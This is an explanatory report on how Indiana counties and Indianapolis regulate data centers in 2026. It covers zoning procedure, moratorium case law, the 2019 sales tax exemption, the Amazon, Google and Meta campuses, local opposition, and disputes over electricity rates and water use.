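# The Indianapolis data center moratorium and Indiana's county restrictions in 2026

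## Who decides where a data center may be built in Indiana

By early July 2026, nearly a third of Indiana's 92 counties had restricted data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind online services and artificial intelligence, according to the Indianapolis public broadcaster WFYI (*Nearly a third of Indiana counties have moved to restrict data centers*, 2026). On July 13, a committee of the City-County Council in Indianapolis, the state capital, recommended pausing new data center approvals until December 31, 2027 (WFYI, *Data center moratorium advances for Indianapolis*, 2026). The pause took effect on August 19, when the Metropolitan Development Commission approved it (Cassel, *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers*, 2026).

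The Indianapolis moratorium and the county restrictions are both part of zoning, the local law that sets how land in each area may be used. Janet McCabe, a senior policy advisor at Indiana University's Environmental Resilience Institute, told WFYI that few state or federal rules deal specifically with data centers. Counties, cities and towns therefore mostly decide where data centers may be built, and which of them decides depends on where the land is.

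### What a data center is and what the rules measure

A data center holds rows of servers, the computers that store and process data for users elsewhere, along with power and cooling equipment and, at many sites, backup generators. The largest are hyperscale data centers, which can draw hundreds of megawatts and usually serve one large technology company. Lawmakers define "hyperscale" very differently. A South Dakota bill on hyperscale centers has a threshold of 50 megawatts, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. According to mjbommar's *Indiana Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory of local pauses, Starke County, Indiana, applied its moratorium to "hyperscale" centers of 5,000 square feet or more, an area smaller than most supermarkets.

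A megawatt is a million watts and measures how fast a site uses electricity. One proposal in the inventory, for 300 acres near Akron in Fulton County, called for 500 megawatts. Running at its maximum all year, a site of that size would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours (500 megawatts times 8,760 hours), though real sites run below their maximum. All of Indiana's data centers together used about one terawatt-hour in 2025, according to the Environmental Resilience Institute's figures in Indiana Public Media's *Indiana counties increasingly turn to local restrictions as data center development grows* (2026).

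Noise limits are set in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy and sounds roughly twice as loud. Indianapolis's draft rules of spring 2026 set a maximum of 65 decibels at the property line at all hours, according to Axios' *Indianapolis scrambles to write data center rule book* (2026). Ogle and Wright (2026), in *Large Utility-scale Solar Ordinances in Indiana*, point out that a decibel limit means little unless the rule also states where the sound is measured and over what period, such as an hourly average. They found that 21 of the 32 counties with noise limits for large solar farms had chosen 45 to 50 decibels.

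A setback is the minimum distance required between a building and a property line or a protected use such as housing. The Indianapolis draft required 200 feet between a data center's main building and residentially zoned land, schools or churches. Like noise limits, setbacks are hard to compare between counties, because one county measures to the wall of a house and another to the edge of the lot.

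### From application to the commissioners' vote

Chapter 36-7-4 of the Indiana Code, the state's planning and zoning law, lays out the procedure. Ogle and Wright found that 82 of the 92 counties have adopted planning and zoning. A zoning ordinance consists of a text, which lists what each kind of district allows, and a map, which puts every parcel in a district. A developer who wants to build a data center on farmland in a district that doesn't allow one usually asks for a rezoning, a change to the map that moves the parcel into a district that does.

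Under section 602 of the chapter, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, the request starts as a petition from the owners of at least half the land. Planning staff review it and write a report for the plan commission, which studies zoning changes and advises the elected officials. Under the advisory planning law, one of the forms of local planning that Indiana allows, a county plan commission has nine members. Four of them are a county commissioner, a member of the county's fiscal body, the county surveyor and the agricultural extension educator, according to Justia's *Membership of commission; county and metropolitan numbers* (2018).

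The plan commission must hold a public hearing within 60 days of receiving the petition, with at least ten days' notice, according to Purdue Extension's *Legislative and Administrative Approval Procedures*. It then votes to recommend approval, recommend rejection, or forward the petition without a recommendation. This vote is advisory. In most counties, the county commissioners, an elected executive board that also legislates on zoning, make the decision. In Lake and St. Joseph counties, the county council makes it.

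The commissioners have 90 days to adopt or reject the rezoning. If they do neither, a rezoning with a favorable recommendation from the plan commission takes effect when the 90 days end, and any other rezoning fails, according to the text of section 608 on the legal website Counsel Stack.

Commissioners have wide discretion in that vote. They must give "reasonable regard" to the community's comprehensive plan, current conditions, the most desirable use of the land, property values and responsible development, but a proposal does not have to satisfy every one. Indiana courts also treat a rezoning as a legislative act, so, according to Purdue Extension, commissioners may meet privately with developers or opponents beforehand, and the due-process rule requiring an unbiased decision-maker does not apply to them. A financial conflict of interest still disqualifies a commissioner.

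Changes to the text of the ordinance follow nearly the same path, except that only the plan commission or the county commissioners can propose them, and landowners cannot start one by petition. In Shelby County, the commissioners hired a code writer, Deborah Luzier, to draft data center rules and set up a committee of officials, utilities and community leaders to review the draft. The draft reached the plan commission in June 2026 (Shelby County Plan Commission, 2026). In a county under the advisory planning law, the commissioners may then amend what the plan commission sends them, and their version takes effect without a second review. If they reject the proposal, nobody can bring it back for a year (section 607.5, FindLaw).

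### Where county rules stop

County zoning usually covers only unincorporated land, meaning land outside any city or town, because cities and towns can run their own plan commissions. Some cities and towns also plan for land up to two miles beyond their borders. If the county already has a plan and ordinance for that land, a municipality that adopted its first plan after June 2019 needs the county's consent, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. Some counties instead use area planning, in which one commission serves the county and the municipalities that join. Shelby County's *Plan Commission* page describes the more common division, in which the county commission serves the unincorporated area and owners inside municipal limits must go to their own city or town.

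A city can move that boundary by annexing land and then applying its own zoning, so a county that restricts data centers can still gain one. Shelby County paused data center applications in February 2026, but a project by the developer Prologis went ahead because the city of Shelbyville handled the annexation and rezoning, according to mjbommar. Boone County's one-year moratorium also applies only in unincorporated areas, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Boone County passes moratorium on data center development* (2026).

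### How Marion County differs

Indianapolis and Marion County have a merged government, with an elected City-County Council as its legislature. The Metropolitan Development Commission decides all rezoning petitions and some variances, according to Documenters' *Marion County Metropolitan Development Commission*. It also acts as the board of the Department of Metropolitan Development, the city department whose staff draft zoning rules. The mayor appoints five of the commission's nine members and the council appoints four, the nonprofit newsroom Mirror Indy (2026) reported. State law allows no more than three of the mayor's appointees and two of the council's to come from the same party, according to the membership rules on Counsel Stack.

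The council has less power to begin a zoning change than county commissioners have elsewhere, because under section 602 only the development commission can propose a change to the ordinance's text. Once the commission recommends a change, the council has 90 days to adopt, reject or amend it. If the council does nothing, the commission's version takes effect. If the council amends the text, it goes back to the commission for up to 45 days, and the council's version stands if the commission approves it or does not respond. If the commission objects, the council can still pass its version by voting for it again within another 45 days, under section 607 in Counsel Stack's text. Otherwise the commission's original version becomes law.

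Council President Maggie Lewis introduced the Indianapolis pause as an amendment to Proposal 238, which created a zoning district for data centers, as Inside INdiana Business reported in *Indy council committee advances data center pause* (2026). The amended proposal then had to return to the development commission in August. If the commission had rejected it, the council could still have confirmed the pause with a second vote.

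The commission has more power over single sites. A rezoning it recommends takes effect unless the council votes to schedule a hearing, by a majority of those voting, at its first regular meeting after receiving the recommendation. The councilor whose district contains the site may ask for that hearing. The rezoning fails if the council rejects it at the hearing.

### Rezonings, variances and special-use districts

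A rezoning changes the zoning map, while a variance exempts one site from a rule without changing the map. Some variances relax a standard such as height or setback, and a "use variance" permits a use that the district forbids. An appointed board of zoning appeals, which works somewhat like a court, hears most variance requests.

For a use variance, the applicant must prove all of the following, as Purdue Extension sets them out:

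- The approval will not injure public health, safety, morals or general welfare.
- It will not substantially harm the use and value of adjacent land.
- The need arises from some condition peculiar to the property.
- Strict application of the ordinance would cause unnecessary hardship.
- The approval will not interfere substantially with the comprehensive plan.

The hardship test can be difficult to meet. In 2025 an Indiana court reversed a variance for a sand and gravel operation because there was no evidence that the owner was unable to keep farming the land or build houses on it. But a developer who meets the tests avoids a vote by elected officials, except in Lake and St. Joseph counties, where the legislative body makes the final decision. DC Blox, a Georgia company, requested a variance for a site on the east side of Indianapolis, and the request was before the development commission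 in July 2026.

A special-use district is a zoning category for one particular kind of use. The proposed Indianapolis district for data centers, SU-47, would require every new data center to go through a full rezoning and a public hearing, Axios reported. The city's zoning code had not previously defined data centers. Shelby County's draft would have a similar effect through an overlay district, which adds rules to a site's existing zoning. A developer could obtain the overlay only by rezoning.

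### The legal basis for a moratorium

A moratorium stops applications or approvals for a limited time, usually while officials write permanent rules. A data center ordinance allows data centers under conditions such as distance from homes, noise limits and water plans. A ban prohibits them indefinitely. According to mjbommar, White County replaced its moratorium with an ordinance, and Marshall County replaced its with a ban.

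Indiana has no general statute on land-use moratoriums. *Development Moratoria* (Palmer, 2025), a presentation from Indiana University's Public Policy Institute, explains that they are subject to the ordinary rules for changing a zoning ordinance. Section 601 of the planning law gives the local legislative body exclusive authority to adopt zoning ordinances, and Franklin County's draft *Data Center Regulations* (June 2026) cites that section in its opening lines. The section also forbids any zoning ordinance until the community has approved a comprehensive plan, a long-range statement of how it intends to develop.

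The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana, applied this rule even to a temporary ban on a single land use in *Pro-Eco, Inc. v. Board of Commissioners of Jay County, Indiana* (1992). In 1989 the company Pro-Eco was preparing to buy a farm in Jay County for a landfill and had spent $214,349 on tests and planning. The county commissioners, who had no comprehensive plan, barred new landfills for up to three years while they wrote one. They argued that this was not zoning because it did not divide the county into districts. The court held that a countywide halt on one land use is a zoning ordinance, so the moratorium was void without a plan. The county could not rely on Indiana's home rule law, which gives local governments general powers, because that law does not override a specific procedure set by statute.

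Ailes, in the *Indiana Law Journal*, describes three cases in which federal courts struck down Indiana moratoriums and the counties had to grant the permits they had tried to withhold. Counties face less risk of having to pay damages. Eherenman recounts in *Zoning Moratoria Under Indiana and Federal Law* that Pro-Eco later sued Jay County for damages and lost, because breaking the state's zoning procedure does not by itself violate the federal Constitution.

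The law is less clear on how long a pause may last. Since July 2025 Indiana has capped local prohibitions on many electricity-generating projects at one year, with no renewal, but FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 36. Local Government § 36-7-4-1109.5* does not mention data centers. The limits on data center moratoriums come from case law. In 1956 the Indiana Supreme Court voided an "interim" ordinance that Madison County had readopted every year for nearly a decade without completing a plan. In 2002 the U.S. Supreme Court held that 32 months of building freezes around Lake Tahoe did not automatically amount to a taking of property that requires compensation, but it left room for "special skepticism" toward any moratorium longer than a year. Eherenman, a Fort Wayne attorney, advises local governments to set a real end date and work on permanent rules in the meantime. The Indianapolis pause has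 an end date but runs for more than 16 months. Huntington County's moratorium has no fixed end, so it is more open to the argument that it is actually a ban.

### Applications already filed

A moratorium generally binds only those who apply after it. Under section 1109 of the planning law, in FindLaw's text, a complete permit application is governed for at least three years by the rules in force on the day the developer files it, even if the local government changes its zoning while the application is pending. Related permits from the same authority get the same protection. Palmer notes that a moratorium therefore cannot be retroactive. Permits that survive a challenge are also protected, because later zoning changes cannot affect an approved use while opponents appeal it, under FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 36. Local Government § 36-7-4-1109.3*.

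Officials who wait for a proposal before writing rules may be unable to apply those rules to it. DeKalb and Huntington counties adopted moratoriums in early 2026 with no known data center applications pending, because they worried that a developer might file before they had standards. The Indianapolis pause came after several projects were under way. Mirror Indy reported in July that it would not affect the approved Metrobloks and Sabey data centers or the plans DC Blox had already submitted.

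The statute is narrower than Palmer's summary, which covers any complete development application. The statute's list of protected permits includes building permits, site plans, special exceptions and variances such as the one DC Blox sought, but not rezonings. A company that has filed only a rezoning petition when a moratorium begins would probably have to use another clause of section 1109, which protects an applicant who "reasonably relies on existing law" for a specific project. The section does not define how much planning or spending counts as reliance.

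## 2019 to 2024: how Indiana attracted data centers, and the first projects to fail

Indiana spent several years recruiting data centers before its counties began to restrict them. *Power of Persuasion*, a magazine profile by Daughters sponsored by the electricity cooperative Hoosier Energy, reports that Indiana had 28 data centers in 2019, while the Columbus, Ohio, area alone had about 26. Tim Comerford, a consultant who helps companies choose sites, told Daughters that taxes put Indiana at a disadvantage. Companies paid sales tax on building materials, computers and support equipment, and also paid property tax on the equipment.

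### The 2019 sales tax exemption

The legislature removed the sales tax on data center equipment in 2019. Supporters of the bill included business groups, construction unions and Digital Crossroads, which had a data center project in Hammond, in the state's northwest corner, according to the Indiana Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 1405*, an update from that session. Senators made two late changes, requiring that 75% of construction materials and labor come from Indiana vendors and raising the maximum length of the tax break for the largest projects from 25 years to 50. The final text, the Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1405* (2019), includes the 50-year maximum but not the vendor rule, although Daughters described the rule as law.

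The act added chapter 6-2.5-15 to the Indiana Code. A data center qualifies if the companies with a stake in it together invest a minimum amount within five years of receiving a certificate from the state. The minimum depends on the county's population:

- $150 million in a county of more than 100,000 people
- $100 million in a county of more than 50,000 and up to 100,000
- $25 million in a county of 50,000 or fewer

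Land, buildings, engineering, lease payments and computers all count toward the minimum. The owner, the operator and any tenant with a contract of at least two years can add their spending to the total, and each can apply for the exemption. The chapter does not require a data center to create a set number of jobs.

Companies apply to the Indiana Economic Development Corporation (IEDC), the state agency that recruits businesses, and must sign an agreement with the agency and report each year how much tax they did not pay. If an owner or operator breaks the agreement, the state can bill that company for the tax, plus interest and penalties. A data center keeps its certification after a sale, but the buyer must sign its own agreement.

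The exemption covers servers, software, cabling, security systems, cooling equipment, backup generators, batteries and substations. It also covers replacements, upgrades and all the electricity the equipment uses. Purchases for administering the building remain taxable.

A certificate lasts up to 25 years, or up to 50 if the investment reaches $750 million. In 2025 the state House passed a bill that would have lowered the investment threshold for a 50-year certificate to $50 million, according to the Indiana Legislative Services Agency's *Indiana House Bill HB1601 Introduced / Fiscal Note* (2025). The amended law, in FindLaw's *Indiana Code Title 6. Taxation § 6-2.5-15-14*, applies the lower threshold only to quantum computing networks and keeps $750 million for data centers.

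These are upper limits, and the IEDC negotiates the actual term. Google's agreement for Fort Wayne starts at 35 years for an $800 million investment and adds five years for each further $800 million, according to IEDC's *Gov. Holcomb announces Google is building a $2B Data Center* (2024). It would reach 50 years at $3.2 billion. Meta's agreement for Lebanon also starts at 35 years, for $1 billion, and would reach 50 years at $6.4 billion under the steps in IEDC's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026). Meta plans to spend well above that amount.

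### What the exemption costs

A company that buys $1 billion of exempt equipment avoids $70 million in sales tax at Indiana's 7% rate. Data centers typically replace their computers every three to five years, according to Inside Indiana Business' *State's effort to attract data centers starting to pay off*. If the company replaced everything every five years at the same price, it would buy $10 billion of equipment over 50 years and avoid $700 million in tax. The total would be lower if the purchase included generators and cooling systems, which last longer than servers, and higher if the company expanded.

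The electricity exemption would save a site with a $500 million annual power bill another $35 million a year. News From The States used a bill of that size to illustrate a 2026 change to the exemption, under which such a site would pay local government at most $350,000 a year. In 2019, lawmakers' analysts estimated a much smaller savings of $12.2 million for all of Indiana's data centers combined, Inside Indiana Business reported.

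Whether the state loses this money depends on what the company would have done without the exemption. A data center that would have gone to Ohio would have paid no sales tax in Indiana. The Indiana Legislative Services Agency said of the similar exemption for quantum computing that the state loses the full amount only if the investment would have come anyway.

WFYI's *Data center tax breaks could leave Indiana $2.2 billion short* (2025) put the total sales tax forgone at roughly $150 million to $900 million, on equipment purchases of $2.2 billion to $13.2 billion. The $2.2 billion in the headline is the low estimate of purchases, not of lost tax. State fiscal analysts said they lacked the data to estimate the exemption's fiscal or economic effect.

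The 2019 act also made it easier for local governments to give up property tax. A city, a town or any county except Marion can exempt a data center's computer equipment for as long as it chooses. To qualify, the companies must invest at least $25 million, and the average wage at the site must be at least 125% of the county average.

### Why the companies came

State officials gave the sales tax exemption much of the credit. Mark Wasky, a lawyer for the state's commerce secretary, told Inside Indiana Business in early 2024 that the IEDC began getting new calls as soon as the law passed, and that Indiana would not be seeing significant data center investment without incentives. A Hoosier Energy manager told Daughters in 2019 that the cooperative had already had five visits and inquiries, all from prospects who said the law was their only reason for considering the state. Both men worked for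 organizations trying to recruit data centers.

The timing suggests that the tax exemption was not enough by itself to attract data centers. Digital Crossroads, the first project to use it, broke ground in 2018, before the law existed, according to Data Center Frontier's *With Almost $14 Billion in Announced Spending, Data Centers Call Indiana Home*. Its backers may have been counting on a tax break, since they lobbied for one the next year. Indiana had no hyperscale data centers, the kind used by the largest technology companies, until late 2023, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana has the juice to fuel surge in data centers*. Experts told the newspaper that the boom came mainly from the computing demands of artificial intelligence and a search for places with available electricity.

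By then about half the states offered data center incentives, so Indiana's exemption probably did more to keep the state competitive than to give it an advantage. Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, which opposes such tax breaks, told WFYI that companies look first for cheap energy and land, and turn to subsidies after they have decided where they want to be.

Electricity is the best documented of the other attractions. The utility Indiana Michigan Power brought Google to Fort Wayne, according to John Urbahns, head of the local chamber of commerce. Urbahns said in a 2024 Daily Journal article that the site had the electric and water capacity the project needed. In Morgan County, southwest of Indianapolis, an unnamed developer wanted a 391-acre site crossed by a transmission line. The county's economic development director told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the line was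 one reason for the choice.

Utilities had a reason to recruit data centers, for which electricity can be up to 70% of operating costs. Hoosier Energy worked with Comerford's firm to identify sites across its territory and offered discounted power for a project's first six years, Daughters reported. Data Center Frontier describes a discount of up to 12% for the first four years, open to customers that used as little as 500 kilowatts on one meter.

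David Rosenberg, then Indiana's commerce secretary, said in 2024 that the state had "ample amounts of both" power and water. But Indiana Michigan Power told St. Joseph County officials that serving Amazon would need significant work on transmission lines and more purchased power, according to Inside Indiana Business' *Officials celebrate collaboration to bring Amazon data center to Indiana*. Amazon's investment was also conditional on long-term energy agreements.

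Cheaper land also led companies to look beyond Chicago and Columbus to parts of Indiana, according to Axios (2025), which noted that the Midwest's cooler weather reduces the need for cooling. Northern Indiana is close to Chicago, one of the country's main data center markets. Eric Bell, founder of the research firm Baxtel, told the Indianapolis Business Journal that companies already operating in Chicago could expand across the state line.

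Other explanations come mainly from people promoting the location. Andy Cvengros, a data center specialist at the real estate firm JLL, said that several projects had chosen Indiana over Illinois to avoid an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans, but the newspaper's article doesn't name them. The mayor of Hobart, a city near Lake Michigan, told Site Selection, a trade magazine, that his city had the 345-kilovolt transmission lines and fiber-optic connections data centers need. Companies look for both, but his account doesn't show how much either influenced a decision.

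The state also directed companies to sites. Rosenberg said the IEDC had been "very strategic" in pointing them to places with enough power and water, and a spokeswoman said the agency had never turned down a project over energy supply, according to the Daily Journal. Google executive Joe Kava attributed the company's expansion in Fort Wayne to a welcoming community and the ability to move quickly, according to Inside Indiana Business' *Google data center investment in Fort Wayne grows to $2 billion*.

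### Amazon, Google and Meta

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, is the largest of the early projects. In April 2024 the company announced it would invest $11 billion and create at least 1,000 jobs. IEDC's *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024) called this the largest planned capital investment in the state's history. Amazon received the sales tax exemption for a full 50 years, and the state offered up to $98.3 million more in tax credits and training grants.

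Crews had begun clearing the land in February, more than two months before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, a profile that draws on satellite images and regulatory filings. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) reported that Amazon opened the campus in October 2025 with seven buildings on 1,200 acres of former farmland. The AI company Anthropic uses the campus to train and run its Claude models.

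Epoch AI estimated that the campus had 18 buildings operating by October 2026, with 1,037 megawatts of power for computing equipment. It put the capital cost so far at $39.3 billion, more than three times the investment announced in 2024, and expected capacity to reach 1,925 megawatts in early 2028. The 2019 law does not cap exempt purchases, so Indiana forgoes more tax as a campus like this one grows. In 2025 Amazon announced another $15 billion for new campuses in northern Indiana, with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity.

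Google's Fort Wayne project also grew before construction was far along. The company first planned to spend $845 million and create about 30 jobs. By the time it broke ground in April 2024, it planned to spend $2 billion and create up to 200 jobs. The site is on the southeast side of the city (Smith, 2024, *Officials celebrate Google's $2 billion investment in southeast Fort Wayne*). It was still under construction in February 2026 (Mirror Indy, 2026). By then Google had also proposed a campus in Indianapolis, which met opposition on the City-County Council.

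Meta broke ground on a data center campus in Lebanon, northwest of Indianapolis, on February 11, 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Details on long-expected Meta data center campus unveiled*, called the project the worst-kept secret in Indiana. Meta plans to spend more than $10 billion on 13 buildings totaling four million square feet on 1,500 acres. It expects to employ about 300 people there permanently and to open the first phase in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Spend More Than $10 Billion on Indiana-Based Data Center* (2026) gives the planned capacity as one gigawatt. The campus is in the LEAP district, an industrial site that the IEDC promotes and that had attracted more than $23 billion in investment since 2022.

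Meta was finishing an $800 million data center in Jeffersonville, in southern Indiana, at the time. Microsoft announced a $1 billion project in LaPorte in 2024, according to Inside Indiana Business' *IEDC announces $27.1B in pledged investments so far in 2024* (2024).

### How many data centers Indiana has

By early 2024, companies had announced at least seven data center projects in Indiana since the exemption passed, three of them cryptocurrency mines. By that fall, according to Axios' *Data centers are suddenly everywhere*, companies had announced nearly $15 billion of investment in 2024 alone, about three-quarters of it from Amazon's New Carlisle project. At the start of 2026, the state had 38 operating data centers and another 37 planned or under construction, according to research that the Environmental Resilience Institute cited in Indiana Public Media.

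Other counts differ. In September 2025 WIBC's *Data Center Disperse* reported that Indiana had 72 data centers, 30% more than in March. The institute's operating and planned sites total 75, a similar number, so WIBC's count may include projects that were not yet running. The Indianapolis Business Journal pointed out that no single organization keeps an official list. Anyone counting has to decide whether to include small facilities and cryptocurrency mines, and whether a campus like New Carlisle is one data center or 18.

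In early 2025 Indiana's data centers used 47 megawatts in total, compared with 1,960 in Ohio and 1,723 in Illinois, according to Baxtel's figures in the same newspaper. By October 2026 New Carlisle alone had about 22 times as much capacity as all of Indiana's data centers were using in early 2025.

### The first defeats in northwest Indiana

The first successful opposition came from Chesterton, a town near Lake Michigan. Wendy Reigel, a former schoolteacher, heard from a neighbor that a developer wanted to build a large data center next to her home. She read about the industry, became worried about noise, environmental damage and property values, and began organizing. In June 2024 the developer, Provident Realty Advisors of Dallas, withdrew its $1.3 billion proposal. Such a withdrawal was unusual at the time, according to InkFreeNews' *Data Center Wave Stalls As Indiana Communities Push Back*.

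Provident then turned to nearby Burns Harbor. Opponents there asked Reigel for advice, and that project also failed. She and others also started a Facebook group to track proposals across the region, and it grew to more than 3,300 members. Reigel says her role is to teach people what a data center would involve, rather than to lead them.

The next project to fail was in Valparaiso, home of Ed Soliday, the state representative who wrote the 2019 exemption. After a contentious public meeting in March 2025, Mayor Jon Costas announced that the developer Agincourt had withdrawn its zoning request.

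Prologis wanted to build a data center in Kosciusko County, a rural area farther southeast. Reagan Templin, who created a Facebook group called "Keep Leesburg Rural," traveled with her husband to New Carlisle, where Amazon's large campus was already under construction, and filmed it for an advertisement against the Prologis project. Other residents pooled money for a lawyer to speak at public meetings. On April 22, 2025, elected officials unanimously rejected the rezoning. Prologis later had more success with its project in Shelbyville.

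Opponents' concerns varied by place. In the more urban areas near Lake Michigan, residents of well-off subdivisions objected to the look of the buildings and the possible effect on home values, while farmers in Kosciusko County feared losing good cropland. Opponents in each place complained of secrecy, because developers often used nondisclosure agreements and did not name the company that would occupy the site. The opponents also used similar tactics, urging neighbors to contact zoning boards and elected officials and to fill the meetings.

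The evidence that these tactics worked is strongest in Kosciusko County, where Commissioner Bob Conley cited community feedback when he voted against the project. The role of protest in Chesterton and Valparaiso is less certain. InkFreeNews credits local opposition for the developers' withdrawals but relies mostly on the organizers' accounts and does not give the developers' reasons.

Each of these victories stopped one proposal in one place. Provident had moved from Chesterton to Burns Harbor, and by the spring of 2025 Reigel was facing another project in Wheeler, also in Porter County. In the fall of 2024, the Citizens Action Coalition, which represents utility customers, had asked for a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers while lawmakers studied how to protect residents, Axios reported.

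## What residents feared, what supporters promised, and the evidence

In *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers*, the Citizens Action Coalition called AI data centers Indiana's "number one threat" to affordable and reliable electricity, the environment and democracy. The group had asked for a statewide pause in 2024. Mirror Indy reported that more than 200 people from 40 counties gathered at the Indiana State Library in February 2026 to press for regulation. According to WFYI, critics also object to noise, air pollution and the loss of land, and question whether data centers create enough lasting jobs to justify them. Governor Mike Braun and the Indiana Chamber of Commerce have welcomed large projects, and supporters point to construction jobs and tax revenue.

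### How much electricity data centers will use

The Environmental Resilience Institute expects Indiana's data centers to use more than 6.5 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about one in 2025, Indiana Public Media reported. Their share of the state's demand would rise from about 1% to more than 6%.

Utility filings suggest much faster growth. In June 2026 the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission, which sets electricity rates, approved a contract between Amazon and NIPSCO, a northern Indiana utility. Demand from Amazon's data centers could reach 2,400 megawatts by the end of 2032, according to the commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026). Running at full power all year, they would use about 21 terawatt-hours, more than three times the institute's 2030 figure for the whole state.

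Amazon's New Carlisle campus would use 6.8 terawatt-hours a year at three-quarters of its October 2026 capacity, so it alone may already match the institute's statewide projection for 2030.

Other estimates are far higher. Indiana Public Media (2026) used figures from the utility commission and the Citizens Action Coalition to put the additional demand at 34.7 terawatt-hours a year, more than all of Indiana's households use. Axios reported that Indiana Michigan Power has estimated that a handful of data centers in northern Indiana will use more electricity by 2030 than all the state's households. Companies may cancel or shrink some of these projects, but the institute's projection looks low.

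### How a data center can raise other people's bills

A utility charges customers over many years for the cost of its power plants and lines, plus a return for its investors. AES Indiana, which serves Indianapolis, charged customers for much of the cost of converting its Eagle Valley plant from coal to natural gas, according to Mirror Indy.

When a utility builds for a data center, the effect on other customers depends on what the data center pays. *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, by the environmental group NRDC, divides that payment into the added cost of serving the new customer and a contribution to shared costs, such as existing lines. Suppose a data center adds $60 million a year to a utility's costs. If it pays $70 million, the extra $10 million goes toward the shared system, and other bills can fall. If a discount lowers its payment to $50 million, other customers may have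 to cover the $10 million shortfall. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) examines how utilities competing for large technology companies can fund such discounts through other customers' bills.

There is also a risk that a data center could use less electricity than planned or close early. A power plant takes decades to pay off, so someone would still have to pay for the plant.

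Some costs come from outside the state. PJM, which runs the grid in many mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and part of Indiana, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is high. Expected demand from data centers has raised auction prices, and grid operators also pass along the cost of new transmission lines, according to Axios' *Indiana electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). PJM's independent market monitor tied data center demand to roughly $23 billion in higher costs across the region through at least 2028, according to an opinion article in Fortune (2026). Indiana Michigan Power is part of PJM, so its customers can end up paying for growth in Virginia or Ohio.

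Electricity was already becoming more expensive in Indiana. In March 2026 the utility commission questioned the state's five largest investor-owned electric utilities about affordability (Axios, *Indiana regulators question energy companies on costs and data centers*, 2026). Data centers used only about 1% of the state's electricity in 2025, so their consumption probably explains little of the price increase up to then, though spending to prepare for new ones could explain more.

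### Special rates for the largest customers

Indiana has used minimum bills, financial guarantees and separate accounts for data centers to try to keep these costs away from households. In February 2025 the utility commission approved new terms for Indiana Michigan Power customers that need at least 70 megawatts. Utility Dive reported that the utility expected its peak demand to grow from 2,800 megawatts to more than 7,000. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Citizens Action Coalition signed the settlement that led to these terms.

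These customers must commit for at least 12 years and pay each month for at least 80% of their contracted capacity, up from 60%, even if they use less. The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail 'landmark' settlement with data centers, utility company* includes a calculation by Ben Inskeep, the coalition's program director, for a 1,000-megawatt data center. It would normally pay $492 million a year, and its minimum would rise from $173 million to $332 million. The higher minimum protects other customers if the data center uses little power, but the commission left the division of costs between data centers and other customers to later cases.

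State lawmakers followed with a broader rule in *HB 1007* (2025). Very large customers on a utility's standard rates must reimburse at least 80% of the project costs reasonably allocable to them, even if they never use the power. Up to 20% of those costs lacks the same guarantee. For a project to serve one such customer, the utility must also show the commission the customer's financial assurances, according to FindLaw.

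NIPSCO's contract with Amazon goes further. An affiliate called GenCo will build and own about 3,000 megawatts of gas plants and batteries, and NIPSCO will keep the cost of new transmission lines in a separate account. NIPSCO has agreed not to recover the arrangement's estimated $7 billion of investment from its other customers. Amazon's parent company guarantees payment, and the contract runs for 15 years.

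Amazon will also pay to use NIPSCO's existing system. NIPSCO will pass that money to other customers as bill credits, worth an estimated $1.1 billion in total and about $7 a month for a household once Amazon reaches full demand.

The Citizens Action Coalition wanted larger credits, and Inskeep proposed charging Amazon the transmission rate that NIPSCO's large industrial customers pay. He estimated that this could raise the credits to as much as $3.5 billion. The commission refused. Its test for a special contract is whether the customer covers the added cost of serving it and contributes something to shared costs, even if less than a full share. The commissioners also found no evidence that Amazon would have accepted a higher price. The coalition called the contract a "sweetheart deal" in its newsletter, *Citizen Power* (2026).

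This dispute is mostly about how large a benefit households should get from Amazon, but a witness for NIPSCO's industrial customers warned of a different risk. If GenCo failed to deliver, NIPSCO would still have to supply Amazon and could buy enough power to raise market prices. The agreement stops NIPSCO from billing other customers for GenCo's failure, but it can't prevent market prices from rising.

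A similar argument followed Google's agreement with AES Indiana for a data center in Monrovia, southwest of Indianapolis. The utility commission approved the agreement on October 7, 2026. According to *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* (Cassel, 2026), the companies and regulators said Google would pay all the costs of the $737 million project, but a consumer group feared that other customers could have to pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades. Spread evenly, $74 million would be about $139 for each of the utility's 533,000 customers.

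AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs* projects savings of about $770 million for those customers over the life of the project, assuming Google uses as much power as AES forecasts. At the contract's minimum level, Google would contribute about $300 million toward fixed costs, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. If AES's modeling is right, even that contribution would exceed the $74 million.

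Deciding who should pay for transmission is hard because the benefits of a line are hard to divide. A substation beside a data center plainly serves that data center, but a regional upgrade may help many customers in several states, as Paullin (2026) explains in *Are data centers really paying their share?* NIPSCO's settlement also leaves open who will pay for some upgrades. GenCo or Amazon must pay unless NIPSCO can show that other customers benefit, in which case NIPSCO may ask the commission to charge those customers a share.

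### Water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat. Evaporative cooling removes that heat by evaporating water, often in a cooling tower, and the site must keep replacing the water it loses. Evaporating a gallon absorbs about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data center that removed 100 megawatts of heat entirely this way would evaporate nearly a million gallons a day, and a 1,000-megawatt campus nearly ten million. This is consistent with the Environmental Resilience Institute's warning that a hyperscale campus could consume millions of gallons daily.

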